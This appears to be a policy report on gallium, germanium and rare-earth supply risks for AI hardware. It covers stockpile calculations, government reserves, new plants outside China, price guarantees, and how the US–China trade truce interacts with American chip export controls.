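A laser maker that cuts its gallium use by 20% and gets 40% of its normal supply from alternative sources needs only the remaining 40% from its stockpile. A stockpile equal to 180 days of normal use therefore lasts 180 ÷ 0.4 = 450 days. If a new gallium plant takes three years to build, the laser maker needs 1,095 × 0.4 = 438 days of stock to last until the plant opens. With only 180, it runs out 645 days too early.

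| Savings plus alternative supply | How long 180 days of stock lasts | Stock needed to last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 days | 1,095 days |
| 40% | 300 days | 657 days |
| 60% | 450 days | 438 days |
| 80% | 900 days | 219 days |
| 90% | 1,800 days | 110 days |

Each extra unit of saving or new supply extends the life of a stockpile by more than the last. Replacing 90% of the lost supply instead of 80% makes the stockpile last twice as long, and at 100% it never runs out. A buyer who can already get most of the lost supply elsewhere can therefore manage with a much smaller reserve than a buyer with no second source.

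The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that savings and new supply start on the first day, but in practice they build up gradually. If they cover 25% of normal use in the first year, 55% in the second and 80% in the third, the buyer needs (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20) × 365 = 511 days of stock, and uses more than half of it in the first year. The formula also assumes that normal use stays constant. If an AI supplier's use doubles in a year, a stock that would last 180 days at the initial rate would last only 90 at the final rate.

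A 2024 USGS study of a Chinese gallium cutoff put stocks outside China at 15 tonnes, or 32 days of normal supply. With plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan still idle, other producers outside China could provide about 30% of normal supply. If users also cut consumption by 20%, the stocks would last about 65 days, but the study assumes the idle plants need six months to restart. Covering those six months would take a stock equal to 90 days of normal supply, or about 42 tonnes. That much gallium would cost about $100 million at the European price of May 2026, a small sum for a government.

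CSIS recommended in 2025 that the US Department of Defense build a reserve of at least 50 tonnes of gallium over five years, but warned that gallium has a shelf life of only one year. The metal doesn't decay, so this presumably refers to how long suppliers guarantee its purity, and the department could sell old metal to refiners and replace it.

### What governments hold

The National Defense Stockpile, the American military reserve, held germanium but no gallium when CSIS checked in 2025. Congress gave the stockpile $2 billion for critical minerals that year. On 30 September 2026 the Pentagon set up a larger programme, FORTRESS America, to keep minerals, fuel and munitions on American soil. *On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War* (Lin, 2026) reports that filling the programme's mineral reserves will take years, partly because the United States lacks domestic supply. The country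 has not mined tungsten commercially since 2015, for instance.

AI companies are more likely to benefit from Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve for manufacturers that the Trump administration announced in February 2026. The US Export-Import Bank approved a loan of up to $10 billion, and private investors are to provide about $2 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *Critical Minerals Project Vault and the New US Critical Minerals Playbook* (2026). The manufacturers decide which minerals and grades the reserve buys. That should help with gallium, because wafer makers can't use low-purity metal until a refiner purifies it.

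*Demand-led Reserves* (Woolcott, 2026) describes a plan covering 60 minerals, with the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committing $500 million each. Woolcott names three buyers: Boeing, the battery maker Clarios and the hard-drive maker Western Digital. Only Western Digital has much to do with data centres.

Project Vault had probably stockpiled little by the autumn. In mid-October VaultCo, the company that runs it, was still preparing to announce its first loans, worth up to $1 billion, to more than a dozen manufacturers, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026). VaultCo did not plan to name the borrowers but might disclose which minerals they wanted.

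The main constraint on stockpiling gallium is finding metal to buy, not money. At $2,400 a kilogram, all the gallium that the world outside China obtained in 2022 would cost about $400 million, or 3% of Project Vault's budget. Buying 50 tonnes in one year would take about 30% of that supply away from factories. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that defence companies have warned that the reserve could increase competition for scarce materials and raise their prices.

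CSIS's *Project Vault* says that where no other country produces enough of a material, some of it may come from China. China would then have to license exports to a reserve meant to protect American firms from China. It might license materials it wants to sell, but it has little reason to license gallium.

Japan and South Korea have kept national reserves for decades. Japan doesn't publish its holdings, but since 2020 its policy for 34 rare metals has been to store about 60 days' use of most of them and up to 180 days' use of those most at risk. South Korea decided in 2023 to raise its average reserve of critical minerals from 54 to 100 days' use. If savings and alternative supply covered 60% of normal use, a 100-day reserve would last 250 days and a 180-day reserve 450. If they covered only 20%, the 180-day reserve would last 225 days.

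The European Union has no reserve comparable to Project Vault, according to IE University's *Project Vault and the Geopolitics of Critical Mineral*. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a trial of joint stockpiling as part of a plan to spend €3 billion on raw materials.

A shared reserve would be cheap for these governments. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year together. *A Multilateral Commercial Stockpile for Critical Minerals* (2025), a Hoover Institution working paper, proposes that the United States and its allies store at least 12 months of peacetime demand. If reduced use and other suppliers covered 60% of demand, a year's stock would last two and a half years, six months less than the three years needed to build the plant.

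### Ore, refineries and by-product plants

New refineries and recovery plants can reduce the need for stocks because the ore is usually available elsewhere. Akimitsu calculated a rare-earth HHI (a measure of market concentration) of 3,394 for reserves (ore that companies could profitably mine), 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for refining. These scores are equivalent to 2.9, 2.0 and 1.2 equal-sized suppliers. China has 52% of the reserves, Brazil has 25% but mines almost nothing, and Australia has 7%.

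Akimitsu concludes that countries built this concentration and could undo it by building refineries elsewhere. This is more true of rare earths as a group than of the heavy ones that China restricts. Most dysprosium, terbium and yttrium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, and the big American mine at Mountain Pass contains very little of them. The reserve index adds all the rare earths together, so it makes the heavy ones look easier to replace than they are.

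Refining is also hard to copy. Neighbouring rare earths are chemically so alike that a refinery has to pass them through hundreds of separation stages. Only a handful of companies outside China sell the equipment, often at much higher prices and with long waits, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. S&P Global writes that rare-earth processing takes more than a decade to develop, but Lynas opened its refinery in Malaysia well within a decade of getting approval.

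Gallium should be easier because alumina refineries have already dissolved it. Akimitsu notes that Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Bauxite contains an average of 50 grams of gallium a tonne, so a refinery that processes 10 million tonnes of bauxite a year handles about 500 tonnes of gallium. Recovering a fifth of that would give 100 tonnes, well over half of what the world outside China obtained in 2022. Akimitsu cites a 2016 estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the world's gallium production.

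Even so, no one has added recovery equipment quickly. China announced its licensing rules in July 2023, and the Greek company Metlen expects to produce its first gallium in the third quarter of 2027, four years later.

### New plants outside China

The table shows each gallium project as a percentage of the 169 tonnes that the world outside China obtained in 2022, because no reliable figure exists for current demand. Published figures for germanium and the heavy rare earths are too poor to calculate a share.

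| Project | Planned output per year | Status | Planned start | Share of non-Chinese gallium demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium: existing plants in Japan and Russia | 9 tonnes (2025 output) | Operating | – | 5% |
| Gallium: Alcoa and Sojitz, Wagerup, Australia | Up to 10% of world supply, about 90 tonnes | Under construction since August 2026 | Probably 2027 or later | 53% |
| Gallium: Metlen, Greece | 50 tonnes | Under construction | Third quarter of 2027; full output in 2028 | 30% |
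| Gallium: Atlantic Alumina, Louisiana | 50 tonnes | Planned, with US government investment | No firm date | 30% |
| Gallium: Rio Tinto, Quebec | Up to 40 tonnes | Under study in 2025 | No firm date | 24% |
| Gallium: Stade refinery, Germany | Up to 40 tonnes | Restart announced by 2025 | 2027 | 24% |
| Gallium: Pavlodar, Kazakhstan | 15 tonnes | Restart announced by 2025 | Second half of 2026 | 9% |
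| Gallium: Korea Zinc, South Korea | About 15 tonnes | Announced in 2025 | 2028 | 9% |
| Germanium: Korea Zinc, South Korea | About 10 tonnes | Announced in 2025 | 2028 | – |
| Germanium: STL, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Up to 30% of world supply, by its owner's estimate | First shipments to Belgium in 2024 | – | – |
| Heavy rare earths: Lynas, Malaysia | No figure by element | Operating and expanding | 2025 | – |
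| Heavy rare earths: REalloys and partner, Canada | No figure by element | In development | Early 2027 | – |

Output of primary gallium outside China is still tiny. Existing plants cover 5% of the 2022 amount, the two under construction would add 83%, and the five that companies have only announced would add another 95%. Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia* gives the Wagerup figure, and CSIS's 2025 survey gives the dates for several of the others. Announced dates are weak evidence of when production will start. Nyrstar planned to add gallium and germanium equipment to its zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, but put the project on hold in 2023 after financing and engineering problems. Korea Zinc has since announced a new smelter there, with production from about 2029.

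Wagerup and Metlen alone could greatly reduce the effect of a Chinese gallium cutoff. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* cites a forecast by the consultancy Rovjok that world demand will grow by 24% by 2030. If demand outside China grew equally fast from its 2022 level, it would reach about 210 tonnes. Together with the existing plants, Wagerup and Metlen would supply 149 tonnes, or 71% of that. In the earlier production-function example (*s* = 0.1), losing the remaining 29% would reduce output by only about 0.3%. If users also cut their consumption by 20%, 180 days of stock would cover the remaining shortfall for more than five years.

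This depends on both plants reaching full output and selling to whoever needs the metal most, and on refiners being able to purify it. By October 2026 Metlen had promised about a quarter of its output to an American technology company. It had also promised up to 16% to a Japanese chemical company, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. American AI companies may therefore get some of this gallium even though the European Union is helping to pay for it.

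New plants also need a cheap way to extract gallium without the restricted Chinese resin. Semiconductor Today's *Indium Corp and Ames National Lab team to establish US gallium* describes an early-stage American partnership to develop an alternative. The partnership will make test batches of up to a few hundred grams, while a commercial plant would need tonnes.

Heavy rare earths will remain scarce for longer. David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue told Keen and Georges that buyers outside China would face bottlenecks throughout 2026 and 2027, and that no notable new capacity would start before 2027. He named yttrium among the elements most affected, so etching-chamber coatings could remain a problem for some time after data-centre buyers have a second source of gallium. S&P Global counts more than 160 rare-earth projects worldwide, but most are far from production.

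### Price collapses and price guarantees

Gallium plants outside China have closed before because prices fell too low. Chinese production grew so quickly from about 2010 that prices collapsed, forcing the plants in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany to close. Each closure made sense for the company concerned, as Akimitsu points out, but together they left almost the whole market to China. Low prices also closed an Australian plant at Pinjarra in the 1990s, before China dominated production, so plants can fail even without Chinese government action.

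It could easily happen again. By Schnebele's figures, China produced 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025 but had capacity for 1,600. The idle 700 tonnes is about four times what the rest of the world obtained in 2022. Even without Chinese dumping, the plants in the table would together produce about 310 tonnes for a market of perhaps 210. "The market is so small it would crash," the economist Ian Lange told AlCircle about the danger of oversupply.

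If Metlen sold 50 tonnes of gallium a year at the May 2026 price of $2,400 a kilogram, it would earn $120 million. At the price inside China, about $315, it would earn about $16 million. A bank can't tell which of these to expect, because the price outside China depends largely on how many licences the Chinese ministry issues. Long-term contracts would reduce the uncertainty, but Metlen's chairman said European buyers had been reluctant to sign them, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). The European Investment Bank is lending €90 million towards a €295.5 million investment in bauxite, alumina and gallium. The loan helps to build the plant but doesn't guarantee the price of its gallium.

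A government could guarantee a minimum price by paying the producer the difference whenever the market price falls below it:

annual payment = (minimum price − market price) × quantity sold

If governments guaranteed $500 a kilogram and the price fell to $315, supporting all 140 tonnes from Wagerup and Metlen would cost about $26 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $3.1 billion that the USGS estimates a one-year gallium cutoff would cost the American economy. The $500 price is illustrative, but it should leave producers a reasonable margin, since AlCircle puts American production costs at just over 20% above China's. On these numbers, China's leverage over gallium is among the cheapest to remove, and progress since 2023 has been slow more because of neglect than because of cost.

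Price guarantees for rare earths cost more, because Chinese refined compounds are five to six times cheaper than Western ones, according to an academic whom Keen and Georges interviewed. In the best-known guarantee, made in July 2025, the US Department of Defense promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. These are the main rare earths in magnets, but China does not require licences for them. The guarantee does little directly for supplies of the elements that do need licences, such as yttrium and dysprosium.

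Japan has mostly bought shares in suppliers instead of guaranteeing their prices. In 2023 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz invested A$200 million in Lynas in return for up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium that Lynas produces from one mine. The Japanese, Australian and American governments are supporting the Wagerup gallium plant. South Korea has relied more on its reserve and on loans to companies than on minimum prices.

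The United States also wants to support mineral prices across a group of countries. *The US Is Internationalizing Its Critical Minerals Industrial Policy*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes a planned trade zone whose members would keep prices up by putting tariffs on cheaper Chinese minerals. Manufacturers would pay for the support instead of taxpayers. Makers of AI hardware could easily afford it, but governments would have to keep adjusting the tariffs together as prices changed.

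### Using less, replacing and recycling

Manufacturers can use less of a material in the same product or switch to something else, and Akimitsu argues that they usually use less. Rare-earth use per unit has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, makers of certain magnets would cut the magnets' heavy rare-earth content by about 43%. They can do this by letting dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, soak in along the boundaries between a magnet's tiny crystals, where it is most effective, instead of mixing it throughout the alloy.

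Savings of that size would make a stockpile last much longer. If alternative supply met 40% of normal demand, raising savings from 20% to 43% would make 180 days of stock last 1,059 days instead of 450, almost long enough for the plant that takes three years to open. But the savings estimate applies to certain magnets, not to lasers or coatings.

Replacing a material often means accepting a worse product. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but Akimitsu says they are only about a tenth as strong as neodymium magnets. He also cites aluminium, which analysts expected to replace copper once copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, but the switch hasn't happened.

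His own figures on cobalt show that replacement can also be fast. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. Carmakers could switch because a cheaper cobalt-free battery was already on sale. Gallium nitride power converters also have an existing substitute, silicon converters, but yttrium oxide has no equally well-tested replacement in etching chambers.

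Kumar and Kotasthane note that chalcogenide glass can replace germanium in some infrared lenses. The germanium this saves can be used in optical fibre. Fibre makers can also avoid germanium in long-distance fibre by using a pure silica core and changing the glass around it, but the wide-core fibre used for short links in data centres still relies on germanium.

Recycling helps most where someone already collects the scrap. American companies recover germanium from old military lenses, optical fibre offcuts and solar-cell wafers. Gallium recyclers rely on factory waste, which would run down quickly in a complete cutoff. If a refiner normally gets 40% of its gallium from its customers' scrap and loses everything else, its output falls to 40% of normal. The next round of scrap then supports only 16%, and the one after that about 6%. Counting factory scrap as a fixed share of alternative supply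 in the days-of-cover formula would therefore overstate how long supplies would last.

Rare-earth recycling will take much longer to matter. Recyclers collect less than 5% of the magnets in discarded products, and the metal in a motor sold today may not become available for ten or twenty years. According to New Energy World's report on an IEA study, recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050.

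## Whether mutual dependence keeps the controls in check

New plants will take years to weaken China's hold on these materials. Until then, fear of retaliation may limit how far China uses this leverage, because Chinese AI companies need foreign chips and Chinese fabs need foreign machines. The United States has a similar reason to limit its chip controls. Since October 2025, each government has suspended some controls in return for the other doing the same, which fits this view. But Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026.

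### Rocks against chips

The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) compares the positions of China and the United States in the supply chain. China is strongest at the start, where companies refine metals, while the United States is strongest at the end, where American and allied companies design chips and build the machines that make them. Each can hurt the other, which the paper calls "mutually assured disruption". The Cold War offers no precedent, because the American and Soviet economies were never connected enough for either side to gain much by cutting trade.

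According to BRG, a country can make advanced chips only if it has every input, including purified materials, machines, software and experienced engineers. China dominates the supply of several materials, but it depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese photoresists and wafers, and manufacturing skills concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. China could stop other countries from making some parts by withholding gallium, but that would not help it make the chips they refused to sell it.

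Two countries that can hurt each other may still do so. A government holds back if

*pL* > *G*

where *G* is what it expects to gain from a restriction, *L* is what it would lose if the other side retaliated, and *p* is the probability of retaliation. Suppose Washington values a new chip rule at $10 billion and thinks Chinese retaliation would cost $15 billion. If it considers retaliation 80% likely, the expected loss is $12 billion and it holds back. At 50% the expected loss is $7.5 billion and it goes ahead. Beijing could therefore lose leverage by making threats and not carrying them out, even if it still controlled just as much gallium.

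*L* also includes only what the other side still supplies. China already can't legally buy the best accelerators or the best lithography machines, so nobody can deter it by threatening to withhold them.

Chinese officials and government researchers describe their controls as defensive. Zhou Mi, who works at a commerce ministry research institute, told Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability. China's 2020 export control law also lets it take countermeasures against any country that abuses its own export controls. After the American chip rule of November 2026, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Under its suspended rules of October 2025, China would have claimed similar authority over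 trade between other countries.

The security explanation is plausible for the ban on sales to military users, which China has kept throughout the truce. It is less convincing for the wider gallium ban, which China suspended as part of a trade deal. Washington's security explanation for its chip controls is also less convincing, because it has let Nvidia sell restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

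### Speed, breadth, cost and durability

| | Restricting materials | Restricting chips and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months, because buyers use up stocks first | Days or weeks for new chips and rented computing; longer for machines already in fabs |
| Breadth | Wide: cars, aircraft and weapons as well as electronics | Narrow for AI chips; wider for chipmaking machines |
| Cost to the state imposing it | Low: China's gallium exports in 2022 were worth about $64 million | High: 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each are worth $3 billion |
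| Durability | For gallium, perhaps until 2028; longer for heavy rare earths | Until China can make comparable chips and machines |

Chip controls are faster and more precise, but material controls have an advantage in bargaining because they are broad. A rare-earth shortage hurts carmakers and defence companies, which have more influence in Washington than a few makers of optical parts. China also gives up little revenue by withholding a metal, which makes the threat easier to believe. American chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and Nvidia has lobbied against them for years.

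Neither side enforces its controls well, and rerouting has weakened both sides' controls, as Carnegie expected. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100 accelerators, that would be about 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power.

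### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October rare-earth rules and promised general licences for several minerals. Fortune (2025) reports that it also agreed to end investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended new port fees on Chinese ships.

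Washington also suspended its "affiliates rule", which had extended export controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its restricted lists. It had issued the rule in late September 2025, ten days before China announced the October package. This is the clearest exchange of an American technology control for a Chinese material control. The suspension probably did little to increase China's supply of AI chips, because any company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence to receive advanced ones. The rule mattered more for other technology, such as chipmaking equipment.

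The two governments disagreed about what China had promised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls, but China kept its older licensing rules. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Beijing's statements after the summit did not mention this, according to S&P Global.

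According to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026), the two sides proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods at the Washington summit in September but had not settled the details by early November. They also agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027. Washington implemented this in November by extending 178 tariff exemptions and its suspension of the affiliates rule and port fees. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China extended its suspension of a 24% tariff, the October package, and measures against 27 American organisations. Since most of these suspensions end within a day of each other, neither side has to give up its controls first.

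The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced even less. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing's account mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls, and that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". That would fit the year-long wait for the first gallium shipment to an American buyer.

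### Whether minerals loosened American chip controls

The evidence that mutual dependence keeps the controls in check is strongest for the summer of 2025. In April the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker accelerator designed to comply with earlier controls. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that it reversed the decision three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Washington also lifted new restrictions on chip-design software that July, after China agreed to resume approving rare-earth exports. But money also played a part in the H20 decision, since Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

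By late 2025 Washington was also letting Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counts the easing of the "technology embargo" among China's gains from its diplomacy with Trump. But *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports a different explanation from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He testified to Congress in December 2026 that Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States and asked for half the proceeds. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. He was describing his own negotiation, so minerals could still have influenced talks he did not attend, but no published agreement links minerals to the H200.

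| Change in American policy | Evidence of a link to minerals | Likely effect on China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software restrictions lifted, July 2025 | Strong: followed a deal on rare-earth exports | Indirect, through Chinese chip design |
| H20 sales allowed again, July 2025 | Strong: the commerce secretary made the link | An increase of unknown size |
| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | Strong: part of the truce | Small |
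| H200 sales allowed, late 2025 | Weak: commentators' inference | Small |

The H200 decision had little effect partly because China restricted how its companies could use it. In July 2026, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under its own import licences. Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China.

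### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had another way to use American chips, which was to rent them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. The bureau, which runs American export controls, published the rule on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It has two main parts:

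- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Exporters also need a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre, in any country, if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

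The second part does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers based in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

Much more computing power is at stake here than in the H200 sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. If the rule stopped both and nothing replaced them, China would have about 40% less advanced compute than forecast. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because officials can approve licences and some companies will evade the rule.

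The effects began within about two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked its AI server manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. By comparison, Japan went nine months with almost no Chinese yttrium oxide without a reported fab stoppage.

China's mineral leverage did not prevent the rule. Domestic politics seems to have mattered more, since the rule followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal in which Huang briefly lost his job. In the earlier inequality, *G* may have risen because the administration now had more to gain politically from looking tough on China. Officials may also have doubted that Beijing would retaliate.

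So far China has not used minerals to retaliate. Its commerce ministry said the US rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

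The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) offers several explanations for this restraint. Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Fear of losing more American technology may have contributed, but these explanations don't depend on it. China can also retaliate without using up its mineral leverage. In August 2026, for example, it answered other American restrictions by tightening export controls on drones and their components.

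Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until about 17 February 2027. The truce expires on 10 January, and the suspension of the gallium ban ends on 27 January. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to extend both before it knows how strictly Washington will treat existing rentals.

### Whose computing power changed

Material controls have probably affected AI compute more by changing chip policy than by causing shortages at factories. No fab or AI data centre is known to have stopped for lack of a restricted material. The mineral dispute helped China regain access to the H20 chip and to chip-design software, so its main effect on AI hardware was to let China have more of it, with little sign that the United States had less.

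The effect could be much larger if fear of retaliation also delayed the November rule. Chinese companies would then have obtained many of the chips they rented or smuggled in 2026 because of China's control over minerals. The evidence for this is circumstantial. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which suggests that some officials wanted the sales for their own sake. Nvidia's lobbying could also explain the delay.

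Japan's experience is harder to reconcile with mutual restraint. Chinese chipmakers rely on Japanese photoresists, wafers and equipment, yet China cut off most of Japan's yttrium and dysprosium. Beijing may have doubted that Japan would retaliate, or it may have cared more about Taiwan than about the consequences. China's truce with the United States did not protect Japan, even though the American chip supply chain needs Japanese products.

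### What could end the balance

New gallium plants outside China would weaken its threat to cut off supply, so Washington would have less reason to limit its chip controls. This may take longer than the plants' opening dates suggest, because a country that refined its own gallium but bought Chinese wafers would still depend on China. Rhodium Group finds that the world generally imports more critical minerals from China inside products such as wafers, magnets and batteries than as raw or refined material. Rhodium also warns that minimum prices for Western minerals could increase this dependence by raising manufacturers' costs and driving them abroad, as seems to have happened to some Japanese magnet makers.

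Progress in Chinese chipmaking would have the opposite effect. Carnegie reported in 2025 that more than 90% of China's advanced chips came from Taiwan. If Chinese fabs could replace them, Beijing could restrict minerals with less fear of losing foreign chips. Its tight limits on H200 imports suggest that it already accepts some shortage to help domestic chipmakers. But those chipmakers still need foreign machines, parts and maintenance, so China would remain exposed for longer than its chip output alone would suggest. Washington needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree before it can use that exposure.

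A war or blockade around Taiwan could remove the restraint on both sides. It would stop most production of advanced accelerators, including those China buys, so neither government could deter the other by threatening to cut off chips. A gallium ban would then add little to the loss of AI hardware, because the fabs would already have stopped.

A smaller dispute over Taiwan, like the one with Japan, is more likely to lead to a mineral cutoff that matters. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that relations could suffer if the United States stopped "doing the right thing" on Taiwan. China could therefore restrict minerals again even if Washington did not change its chip controls any further.
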